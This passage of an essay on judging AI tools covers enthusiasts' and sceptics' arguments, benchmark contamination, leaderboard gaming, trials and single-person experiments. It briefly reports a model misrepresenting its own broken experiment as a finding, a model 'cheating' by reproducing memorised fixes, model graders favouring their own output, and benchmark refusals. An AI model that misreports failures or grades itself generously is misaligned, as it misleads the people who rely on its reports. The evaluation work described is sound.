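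Collins's knowledge had also gone out of date. He thought the physicists were wrong about why a detector should be underground. After many enquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds. A critic of AI tools could make the same mistake after a much shorter absence. Collins thought a short conversation could have fixed such technical gaps, but that it would take years to relearn whose claims to take seriously.

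### Should people refuse to try the tools?

Bjarnason advises people never to experiment on themselves with chatbots, which he calls "psychological hazards". He thinks chatbots trick people in ways that intelligence and willpower can't prevent, so the only defence is to avoid them. He knew about electronics as a teenager, but a good salesman still sold him a bad CD player, and he concluded that knowledge is poor protection.

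The experiment by Yu and colleagues gives him some support, since just two tasks with a chatbot were enough to weaken people's correct belief that working alone was faster. But an experience that misleads people about whether a tool saves time can still teach them other things about it. The same two tasks could have shown them whether the chatbot added up a column of numbers correctly.

Abstaining, like quitting early, also leaves errors uncorrected. Published studies could correct them, but Bjarnason thinks impartial research on AI is "next to impossible at the moment", so he is asking people to wait for evidence he doesn't expect soon. If everyone took his advice, researchers couldn't run the trials, because trials need people to use the tool.

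Bennett gives a better reason to wait when he argues that people may lose little by it. If AI never transforms programming, late adopters won't have missed a revolution. If it does, he expects the breakthrough to make much of today's skill with AI obsolete. But a tool can be useful without being revolutionary. If it would save someone 10% of their working time, they would lose about five weeks of work by waiting a year.

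### "You are using it wrong"

When critics try a tool and it fails, enthusiasts often blame the method or the model. Glyph complained in 2025 that whenever a tool failed, they said he should have used a different one, such as a better paid model instead of a free one, Claude instead of ChatGPT, or an agent instead of a chatbot. He asked which configuration he would have to try before he could make a categorical claim. By January 2026, he had made it a rule that people arguing with him must not tell him to "just" use a better model, a newer version or a prompting trick.

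Results from one model used in one way can't justify a claim about all AI tools. However many failures a critic collects, they can't disprove that some model, used in some way, can do a job, because there is always another combination to try. Tests can disprove the narrower claim that a particular model does the job when people use it in a particular way. An enthusiast who starts with the narrower claim and retreats to the broader one is no longer giving useful advice.

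Enthusiasts are sometimes right. The 2026 proof about matrix multiplication showed that it was wrong to conclude from GPT-4o's failures that AI could never do original mathematics. When METR repeated its trial with newer tools, the estimates moved in the direction enthusiasts had predicted, although selection effects made the size of the change uncertain.

Bennett argues that repeating the reply discredits it, because if people keep saying that the latest model is finally the revolutionary one, they must have been wrong every time before. This is a good reason to distrust their forecasts, but it doesn't show that the latest model fails. A more modest claim, that each new model can do some jobs the last one couldn't, could be true every time.

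The reply becomes empty when an enthusiast blames the user for every failure and credits the tool with every success, because then no result can count against the tool. To avoid that, the enthusiast should name the model, method, task and expected result before the test starts.

For example, suppose a critic thinks an agent can fix 30% of a certain kind of bug, and an enthusiast thinks it can fix 80% if the user follows a particular method. They choose ten such bugs and agree that the agent passes if it fixes at least six. If the attempts are independent, the agent will pass about 97% of the time if the enthusiast is right and about 5% of the time if the critic is right. A pass would favour the enthusiast by about 20 to 1, and a fail would favour the critic by about 29 to 1.

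They also need to agree on how many configurations to try. If the enthusiast can try up to five, switching models or methods after each failed test, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 22%, even if all five are as poor as the critic thinks.

To find out whether the critic's skill was the problem, the enthusiast can try the same tasks with the same model. If the enthusiast fails too, blaming the critic's method is much less convincing. If the enthusiast succeeds, skill probably made the difference, and the time needed to learn it is one of the tool's drawbacks. Bennett objects that advocates can't claim both that AI coding takes long practice and that it lets anyone write software. Both claims could be true if a payment system takes long practice and a private recipe list doesn't, but advocates would have to say which kind of job they mean.

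### When sceptics explain away success

Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by attributing every success to luck, copying or the user's skill. Glyph admits that he is predisposed to see good AI art as plagiarism or as what remains after thousands of terrible attempts are discarded. He also searched for copied passages in Claude's OAuth library and found none, but remarked that a good plagiarism machine would hide its copying. He was partly joking, but the search was a weak test because a model can adapt code without repeating it word for word. Still, finding no copied passages should count at least slightly in Claude's favour if finding some would have counted against it.

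People can test each of these explanations. If a success was luck, the tool should usually fail when someone repeats the task in a fresh session. A tool that succeeds one time in five has less than a 1% chance of succeeding three times in a row. If the tool was copying, it should do much worse on problems written after its training data were collected. If the user's skill explains the success, a less experienced person should do worse with the same tool and instructions. Even then, the tool might be useful to skilled people, unless they do just as well without it. A sceptic who won't say in advance what result would change their mind can dismiss any success, just as an enthusiast can dismiss any failure by blaming the user.

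### Which claims need first-hand use?

People usually have to use a tool to find out whether they like working with it, and to learn the parts of using it well that are hard to put into words. Testimony and similar experiences can help, but people will normally learn more about whether they like a tool by trying it for an afternoon.

Published results are enough to show that a tool can do a task, as long as others can inspect the work. Someone who has never used AI for mathematics can accept a proof that Lean has checked. Estimating average reliability and uplift takes many cases, and one more person's use adds almost nothing. People can also judge a tool's effects on others without using it themselves. Glyph's objections to AI's energy use and to the way companies gather training data may be right or wrong, but his inexperience with the tools doesn't weaken them.

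Deciding whether a tool will help with one's own work takes both published results and first-hand experience. Published results show how much the benefit varies and how badly users can misjudge it, and trying the tool on real tasks helps show whether those results apply. A manager choosing a tool for a team also needs both, but the first-hand experience can come from staff who have used the current version, including those who disliked it.

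## Are benchmarks and trials better evidence than experience?

Benchmarks and trials avoid many of the problems with personal reports, but they have their own faults. A manager who relies on published results has to trust the tests behind them.

### What a planned test adds

In 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well AI does professional work. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes the method. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience designed realistic tasks that would take a person four to seven hours on average. AI models and other experts then did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which ones came from AI.

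This design deals with several weaknesses of the argument from use. The experts wrote the tasks beforehand, so nobody could choose only those that had gone well. Graders aren't told who did the work, so they can't easily favor or penalize AI, though they may sometimes guess from the style. They compare the AI's work with a human expert's, so they don't have to imagine what a person would have produced. A bad result also lowers the score, whereas a user might blame the prompt and forget about it.

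GDPval still can't measure uplift, because it compares a model working alone with an expert working alone. An expert who used the model might do better than either, or might lose time correcting its work. The tasks also come from 44 mostly digital occupations, which are far from representative of the American workforce, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes.

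### Questions the model has already seen

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose 30% of the questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only half of the others. It will score 65%, but users should expect it to solve only 50% of new problems of the same kind.

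In 2026 the security company Endor Labs asked Claude Fable 5 to fix 200 real vulnerabilities. Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that the company confirmed cheating on 38 of them, almost always because the model had reproduced a published fix from its training data. Someone whose program has a well-known flaw may be glad that the model can reproduce the fix, but someone with a new flaw can't count on that.

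Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They add that a popular benchmark can lose value without leaking, because developers keep whatever methods raise scores on it. They cite GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and report that models scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind written by researchers.

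Testing a model on newer material can also show that its score doesn't come only from memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old. Mantell and Stewart explain in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the models knew a lot about the game, so the researchers also tried them on a sequel released in 2026. At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest level is easier, and familiarity with the original may still have helped, but that familiarity can't explain all of the model's success.

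Using a model on a company's unpublished code has an advantage over testing it on public benchmarks. The model is unlikely to have seen the code before, so its successes are probably not remembered answers.

### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what the test was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the test was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight benchmarks took all its questions from whatever data were readily available.

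A benchmark built from convenient questions can mislead in ways that aren't obvious. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. An accountant would care about this difference but couldn't see it from the label "mathematical reasoning".

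Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although chance can affect a score a lot. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will usually score between 53% and 67% on 200 independent tasks. A three-point difference between two models on such a test would be weak evidence that one is better.

The review's percentages are approximate, because two experts who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covered conference papers published from 2018 to 2024, but not the tests that AI companies and testing firms publish themselves.

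Even a well-designed benchmark requires choices about scoring. Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions because of Anthropic's safety policies, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them instead. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers accepted the older model's answers, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. The first ranking is more useful to someone who has the same fallback and is happy with its answers.

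The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, which can hide differences that matter to a particular user. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke the index down and found that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose by the overall score would have picked the model with the weaker programming results.

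### Leaderboards and graders

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote. But voters who can't detect errors will still tend to choose the more convincing answer, as the judges did in the experiment on RLHF.

Companies can also raise their ranking without improving their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, purely by chance.

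Companies whose models appeared more often also received more data about what voters ask and prefer. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared about 30%. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test drawn from Arena prompts. The gain shows that a model can learn to please Arena's audience, but not that it became better at other work. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

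The organisers have since changed some of their methods. They rejected the proposal to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public can't try those models, but said they would change how they choose which models to show. The default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This reduces the advantage of long answers full of headings, but it can't correct votes for answers that are persuasive and wrong.

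About 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a language model for at least some of the marking. This is much cheaper than paying experts, but a model may favour its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model deserves to win half of its contests but, as the grader, also awards itself a fifth of those it should lose, it will appear to win 60%.

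People can measure this bias by grading a random sample of the same answers without knowing who wrote them. Sometimes the bias doesn't affect the conclusion. In the experiment that gave models false labels, GPT-5 might have graded work done with GPT models too generously. But the researchers assigned the labels at random for each model, so this bias would not explain why the labels didn't change the grades.

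### Why trials are often out of date

A benchmark can provide a score on the day a new model appears, but researchers running a randomised trial need months to recruit people, watch them work and analyse the results. By then, the tools the participants used may be obsolete. METR's first trial, for example, tested AI from early 2025.

This delay may help explain why surveys usually find larger productivity gains than trials do. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the difference could therefore come from real improvement in the tools.

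METR also expects trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because somebody has to do the comparison tasks without it. The tasks on which AI helps most are therefore the most expensive to study. At the second trial's rate of $50 an hour, the 20-hour job that one developer held back would have cost METR $1,000 without AI and $100 with it.

### Two tests closer to real work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product design, game development, data analysis and scientific writing. An agent succeeded only if a reasonable client would accept its work. A panel of 40 judges decided this, according to *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025). The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety, found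 that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard. Another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with cut-off videos, missing files or empty folders.

In November 2025 Mazeika told Tech Brew (2025) that things could look very different in five years, but scores rose sharply within one. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months after the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A sceptic who still quotes the 2.5% figure is judging AI by old tools, just as much as someone who last tried ChatGPT in 2022.

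The rise came partly from better models and partly from the Center for AI Safety's use of stronger scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a job in steps. Someone who types the same request into an ordinary chat window may get a worse result. The index counts a nearly finished project as a failure, even if a freelancer could have completed it in ten minutes, so 41.3% is not an estimate of uplift.

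Epoch AI used a different method, testing models on its own staff's work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had already tried to automate his job. In a post about that attempt, Epoch AI argued that people should more often try AI on tasks they do regularly and judge the results themselves. For the larger test in October 2026, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

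In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' work against a list of things they would expect from a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of these requirements on average. The researchers still considered this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the conclusion might well have believed it.

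Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met its staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, but when people graded their work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

This 17-point difference is good evidence that informed local judgement is valuable. An index that combines many benchmarks had not shown it, and detecting it required people who knew what a useful experiment or a clear chart looks like. But Epoch's researchers didn't rely on impressions from using the models. They gave every model the same tasks, allowed one attempt and counted the failures. If they had rewritten their prompts until each chart looked right, they might have concluded that both models were excellent.

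The result is also specific to Epoch. With about 11 tasks, a few unusual results could account for much of the gap, and the graders were judging tools that might one day replace them. In the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering. A law firm choosing between the two models would have little reason to prefer Epoch's ranking.

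Epoch's headline result, "no model met the standard on any task", also excludes a simple chart-making task that the researchers removed in October because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that AI can do keeps a test difficult, but it makes the result sound worse than the models' record on all of Epoch's work.

Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41% of one set of real projects and on none of another. These results are compatible because the tasks differed and a client buying a single piece of work may accept something that an employer would send back. The claim that an AI tool is "good enough for real work" means little unless we know whose work it is and who has to accept it.

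### What each kind of evidence misses

METR compares four kinds of evidence about what AI can do.

| Evidence | Main strengths | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standard tasks that are easy to repeat | May overstate performance in real use, favour tasks that are cheap to mark, and be hard to translate into practical benefits |
| Randomised trials | Careful comparisons, sometimes close to real work | Very expensive, and hard to translate into wider effects |
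| Data from everyday use | Very large, fairly cheap, and covering many kinds of task | Selection effects, and unclear causes |
| Surveys | Cheap and broad, and able to ask about things that are hard to measure otherwise | People struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately |

METR's survey of technical workers also had a selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR suggests that companies instead survey managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people doing the work. That seems more likely to be true of researchers than of a manager who chose the tool and has to defend its cost.

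One kind of evidence can sometimes fill a gap in another. For example, METR had to ask the developers in its second trial how often they held back tasks, because the recorded times couldn't show it. People who misjudge how much time they save can still reliably answer simpler questions, such as whether they held back a task.

### When a test and experience disagree

A benchmark's ranking and a person's experience can differ and both be right, though people often dismiss the benchmark when this happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, although Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. If both models can write a good email, someone who mainly uses them for email won't notice a difference that appears only on harder work.

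A real conflict between experience and a benchmark is harder to resolve. Suppose a programmer finds that model A works better on her code than model B, but a benchmark of similar tasks ranks B higher. She concludes that the benchmark is contaminated, while its defenders conclude that she is using B badly. Each side judges a test by whether it gave the answer they already believed.

The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. His book *Changing Order* (1985) describes early attempts to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, but other physicists built their own detectors and found nothing. To judge whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether the waves were strong enough to detect, and to learn that they needed a good detector.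 Each side could therefore blame the other's detectors. The regress resembles the ancient problem of the criterion, but it concerns one disputed result, so the two sides can look for facts they both accept.

People have similar arguments about tests of AI tools. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular set of tools for building websites, ran each task in its benchmark three times. Claude Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official one, and the testers wrote that it "got unlucky". With only three runs per task, chance may have lowered the official score, but it could also have raised the preliminary one, and only more runs could show which. On Hacker News, a commenter suspected that enthusiasts would find fault with an unfavourable test whether it used large tasks or small ones.

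One way to resolve this is to try the test on cases where both sides know the answer. Physicists sent pulses of known energy into their detectors, and the critics' analysis method was better at finding them than Weber's. Weber had also reported matching signals from two detectors, but because of a time-zone error he had compared recordings made about four hours apart. A passing wave could not have caused those matches, so his method was finding signals where there were none.

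Collins argued that such checks can't settle a dispute by logic alone, because a real wave might differ from the test pulses. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the checks together gave physicists good reasons to reject Weber's claim. Franklin's view is more convincing, because Weber would have needed a separate excuse for each failed check. Testers can check an AI benchmark by submitting one solution that everyone agrees is correct and another with a deliberate mistake. If the marking scheme rejects the first or accepts the second, the benchmark is faulty. Planted mistakes can test the programmer's own judgement in the same way.

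Agreement between different methods also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together if the tests measure the same ability, and should be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities. If a mathematics benchmark ranked models exactly as a history quiz did, it might be measuring general knowledge or skill at taking tests. But agreement is weak evidence when the methods share a fault, as two benchmarks do if they are based on the same leaked exam papers. The programmer's experience and a benchmark of newly written problems have fewer faults in common, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence.

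Successful predictions can settle a dispute that neither side's past results could. In 2015 two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart recorded gravitational waves with the shape that Einstein's theory predicts for two merging black holes. The waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to detect. Tests of AI tools support more modest predictions. When Epoch's researchers found that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart, they began to automate part of that work. If the staff keep having to redo the charts, they will know that the test was too easy.

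## How can a person combine their own experience with studies?

Epoch could test models on its own work because it had researchers to write the tasks and grade the results. One person can copy much of the method with a chatbot subscription and a stopwatch, but should first decide which claim to test.

### Which evidence suits which claim?

If the question is whether a tool can do a task, one checked success answers it and there is nothing to average.

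Personal experience is nearly useless for detecting rare harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. If this happens once in 1,000 tasks, someone who has done 300 has a 74% chance of never having seen it. Researchers can look at far more cases. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026), a critique of how companies assess these tools, cites an analysis of more than 300,000 changes that AI had made to software. Over 15% of the changes introduced at least one quality problem, and nearly a quarter of those problems stayed in the code long-term. A programmer who had moved on to another project would not have noticed them. Studies are also better than personal experience for measuring average effects and finding errors that users can't recognise.

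Many people have both a published average of how much an AI tool helps and some experience of their own, and the two often differ. Their own checked results deserve more weight when the question is about their own tasks or when the tool is newer than the studies.

### Weighing a personal log against studies

Suppose studies suggest that a tool saves people 10% of their time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. If the savings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people save between −5% and 25%. One user has timed their own tasks with and without the tool and measured a 30% saving. They timed only a few tasks, so the standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to have moved the result, is 20 points.

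Precision weighting combines the two figures by giving more weight to the less uncertain one. A figure's precision is 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation or standard error).

1. The studies have a variance of 15², or 225, and so a precision of 1/225, or about 0.0044.
2. The log has a variance of 20², or 400, and a precision of 1/400, or 0.0025.
3. The log's share of the total precision is 0.0025/0.0069, or 36%.
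4. The user therefore moves 36% of the way from 10% to 30%, which gives about 17%.

The remaining uncertainty is 12 points, less than that of either source alone.

Now suppose the user timed nothing, so the 30% is only an impression. Chance still affects it, but the user's judgement may also be biased by an unknown amount. If this bias has a standard deviation of 40 points, the variance rises to 20² + 40², or 2,000. The impression's weight falls to 10%, and the combined estimate is about 12%.

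| The user's evidence for a 30% saving | Variance | Weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed log | 400 | 36% | 17% |
| Timed log with four times as many tasks | 100 | 69% | 24% |
| Impression | 2,000 | 10% | 12% |
| Impression from any number of tasks | at least 1,600 | at most 12% | at most 12.5% |

Recording more tasks makes a log more precise, but it doesn't remove bias in the user's judgement. An impression formed over five years is therefore little better evidence of whether the tool works than one formed over a few weeks.

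The 15 points must describe how much the saving varies between people, although studies more often report the uncertainty in the average. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, stresses the difference between a treatment's average effect on a group and its effect on one person. A huge study might estimate the average to within one point even if some people saved 40% and others lost time. A user who put that one point into the calculation in place of the 15 would give their own log a weight of only 0.25%.

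If the tool is much newer than the studies, the user should also treat the published figure as less certain. Doubling its standard deviation to 30 points would raise the log's weight to 69% and the combined estimate to 24%.

### When errors run mostly one way

The calculation for the impression assumed that people are as likely to understate a saving as to exaggerate it. Most errors researchers have measured were exaggerations, including the 39-point perception gap in METR's first trial. A user who expects to exaggerate by 20 points should subtract them before combining the figures. The impression then falls from 30% to 10%, which matches the studies, so the estimate stays at 10%.

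Subtracting METR's full 39 points would turn the impression of a 30% saving into a 9% loss and lower the estimate to 8%. A favourable impression can therefore count against a tool. If people exaggerate by 39 points, someone with an average saving of 10% should feel that they save 49%, so a feeling of 30% suggests a below-average saving. The correction is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and the freelancers who used Copilot erred in the other direction.

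The method also assumes that people who save more time report saving more. If nearly everyone says "about 30%" however much time they save, their impressions should get no weight. A timed log avoids most of this problem, but if the user chose which tasks to give the tool, the log may compare easy tasks with hard ones.

### A trial with one person

Doctors faced a similar problem when a patient might respond to a drug differently from the average. In an n-of-1 trial, one patient alternates several times between a treatment and a comparison, often in random order. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea in medicine to a 1953 paper by Hogben and Sim, though it had no effective advocate until Gordon Guyatt took it up thirty years later. More than 2,000 patients have since taken part in published trials.

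The design suits conditions that last, and treatments whose effects wear off when the patient stops. Office work fits fairly well, because new tasks keep arriving and people can usually go back to working by hand. Someone could run a single-person trial of an AI tool like this:

1. Define the two ways of working. In *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026), James Shore advises people to practise both first, and to include any other improvements, such as quicker approvals, in both. The comparison could also be between an expensive tool and a cheap one.
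2. List the tasks before assigning any of them. A participant in METR's first trial admitted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.
3. Forecast how long each task would take by hand. The forecast has to come before the coin toss, since people who know they will use AI may give a lower figure.
4. Toss a coin for each task and keep to the result. A task assigned to AI still counts as an AI task if the user gives up on the tool and finishes by hand. Otherwise the tool's worst failures would disappear from its record.
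5. Time everything, including writing prompts, checking and later repairs. For agents that run unattended, it helps to record both the person's active time and the total time until the job is finished. METR limited people by active time in its recent pilot comparing two Claude models.
6. Ask someone else to judge the finished work without knowing how it was made, so that a faster but worse result doesn't pass for a saving.
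7. Decide in advance when to stop and how to analyse the results. If a tool makes no difference, someone who tests for an effect ten times along the way, and stops at the first "significant" result, has about a 19% chance of finding one instead of 5%.

The forecasts make it fairer to compare tasks of different sizes. Someone who usually takes three times as long as they forecast, but only one and a half times as long with AI, is working twice as fast. But a forecast can become a target. Shore plotted data from a video game's development and found that nearly a fifth of the tasks took exactly as long as estimated, which he interprets as work expanding to fill the time. Hiding the forecasts until the end may help.

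Medical n-of-1 trials face two problems that also apply here. First, a drug's effect can carry over into the next period, so researchers often leave a gap for it to wear off. But a programmer who repairs a program by hand will still remember what they learned about it after a gap, and that knowledge may speed up their next task with AI. Second, neighbouring tasks tend to resemble each other, because they involve the same difficult client or fall in the same tiring week. Standard statistical tests assume that measurements are independent, and De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which 84% of medical n-of-1 trials ignored this problem. Tossing a coin to decide whether to use AI for each task, instead of using it one month and not the next, reduces both problems.

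A user always knows whether they are using the AI, unlike a patient who takes a placebo without knowing it. If they try harder when the AI is switched on, any improvement from the extra effort will look like an effect of the tool.

Even a careful trial's result can depend on the analysis. Daza describes a trial of whether short nights raised one person's blood glucose. The planned analysis found a small increase that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted their statistical model, the effect was no longer detectable (p = 0.66). Planning the analysis prevents people from choosing the answer they prefer, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan was right. The monitor took a glucose reading about every 14 minutes, but the trial had only eight treatment periods. Similarly, someone who times a job minute by minute still has data from only one job.

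### How many tasks would it take?

In a trial with one person, the ability to detect an effect depends on how many times that person repeats the comparison. Task times are usually skewed, with a few very long ones, so analysts compare their logarithms. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the log times and *δ* is the difference the trial should detect, the number of tasks needed in each condition is roughly

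*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real effect of the stated size. A 20% saving multiplies the time by 0.8, and the natural logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223. If *σ* is 0.6, the user needs about 113 tasks in each condition, or 226 in total. At five suitable tasks a week, that takes about 45 weeks, and the company may well have replaced the model by then.

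Detecting a halving of time takes only about 12 tasks in each condition, while detecting a 10% saving takes about 510. Good forecasts of task times also reduce the number of tasks needed, because they explain some of the variation between tasks. If the logarithms of the forecast and actual times have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the forecasts removes 36% of the variance and reduces the 113 tasks to about 73.

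A shorter trial can still be useful. With nine tasks in each condition, an estimated 30% saving would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, as in the log above. A result that uncertain is inconclusive by itself, but the log's result was still enough to move the combined estimate from 10% to 17%.

### What people found when they tried

In *Where's the Shovelware?*, the programmer Mike Judge (2025) describes testing his belief that AI made him about 25% faster, which he had begun to doubt after reading about METR's first trial. He estimated how long each task would take by hand, then tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI. After six weeks, the median result was 21% slower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data. He had better grounds for ruling out a doubling of his speed, since an effect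 that large would probably have shown up by then. Yet Judge also told developers who found the tools clunky to "trust your gut", although his own gut had told him that he was 25% faster.

*Agentic coding* (2026) reports another programmer's 52 small tasks from October 2025 to March 2026, also assigned by coin toss. The 27 tasks given to an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash typically took 34% longer than forecast, and the 25 done mostly by hand took 8% longer. Relative to the forecasts, the agent's tasks therefore took about 24% longer than the others. If the ratios of actual to forecast time follow the usual skewed pattern, the results are consistent with the agent taking anywhere from about 15% less time to 80% more. The programmer claims "no effect" in the title and a slower agent in the summary, but the data are too few to establish either. The programmer also reviewed all the agent's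 code and often reworked large parts of it.

Both trials tested models that companies have since surpassed, so their methods are now more useful than their results.

Adevinta, which runs online marketplaces, compared three coding assistants in May and June 2025 (Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero, 2026, *A Pragmatic Evaluation of Software Engineering AI Tooling*). In the study, 77 engineers recorded 165 tasks from their normal work, with an estimate of how long each would take without AI. Excluding the longest 5% of tasks, the saving was about 43% with Claude Code, 24% with Cursor and 2% with GitHub Copilot. Nobody worked without AI, so these figures compare actual times with guesses and are weak evidence of how much time each tool saved. The ranking is more believable, because a habit of guessing too high or too low would affect all three tools in the same direction. But the company assigned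 tools to whole teams without randomising, and Claude Code used powerful models far more by default. Adevinta needed to choose one tool for more than 2,000 engineers, and this evidence was a much better basis for that decision than a vote.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the speedup from AI without asking anyone to work without it. It took 5,305 records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work by hand. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR thinks the true gains were substantially lower, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. When it asked several of the staff to estimate their own speedups, every answer was lower than the calculated figure. A model's estimate of the time saved therefore shouldn't be treated as a measurement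 any more than a person's should.

### Cheaper checks

Most people will never do 226 timed tasks, but some smaller habits can correct particular errors.

One way to combine the two is to write down a prediction before running the tool, such as "80% likely to work first time". If only 12 of 20 tasks given that prediction succeed, the user has been too confident. Users can also test the tool on tasks they have already done, as Epoch AI did in its account of automating a researcher's job. They then know what a good result looks like, though they should give the tool only the information they had when they began.

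A user can estimate how many errors they miss by auditing a random sample of the outputs they accepted. Suppose someone accepts 300 outputs over three months after their usual checks. They choose 30 with a random-number generator, check those fully against original sources, and find three errors. An estimated 10% of the accepted outputs are therefore wrong, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. If they also caught and rejected 20 wrong outputs over the same three months, they caught 20 of an estimated 50 errors, or 40%. The interval for that detection rate is wide, from about 20% to 75%, but at 15 minutes per output the audit takes less than eight hours.

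METR used an audit of this kind in its study of Claude Code sessions. It had to separate messages typed by people from messages generated by software. To check the labels, it inspected 100 randomly chosen "human" messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of that user's "human" messages could still have been mislabeled.

A user can measure their detection rate more directly with planted errors. A colleague can take 50 correct outputs, put a mistake in ten of them and mix them into the user's normal reviewing. If the user finds six, their detection rate is about 60%, although with so few errors it could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The mistakes should resemble ones the tool really makes, because errors such as a misspelt name are too easy to spot. The user should not know when the test is happening, and the colleague must keep a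 list of the planted mistakes and remove them all before the work goes out.

A log of failures can supply realistic mistakes to plant. It should record the date, the model, the task, what went wrong, how the user found out and how long the repair took. Sánchez Hernández and Salvadó Ferrero had their engineers record whether the AI finished each task, helped with part of it or couldn't help. The user also needs to count every attempt and return to old entries, since problems can appear late. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites a study of 807 software projects that adopted Cursor. The projects had a large but temporary increase in speed and a lasting increase in code complexity.

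### What a useful anecdote should report

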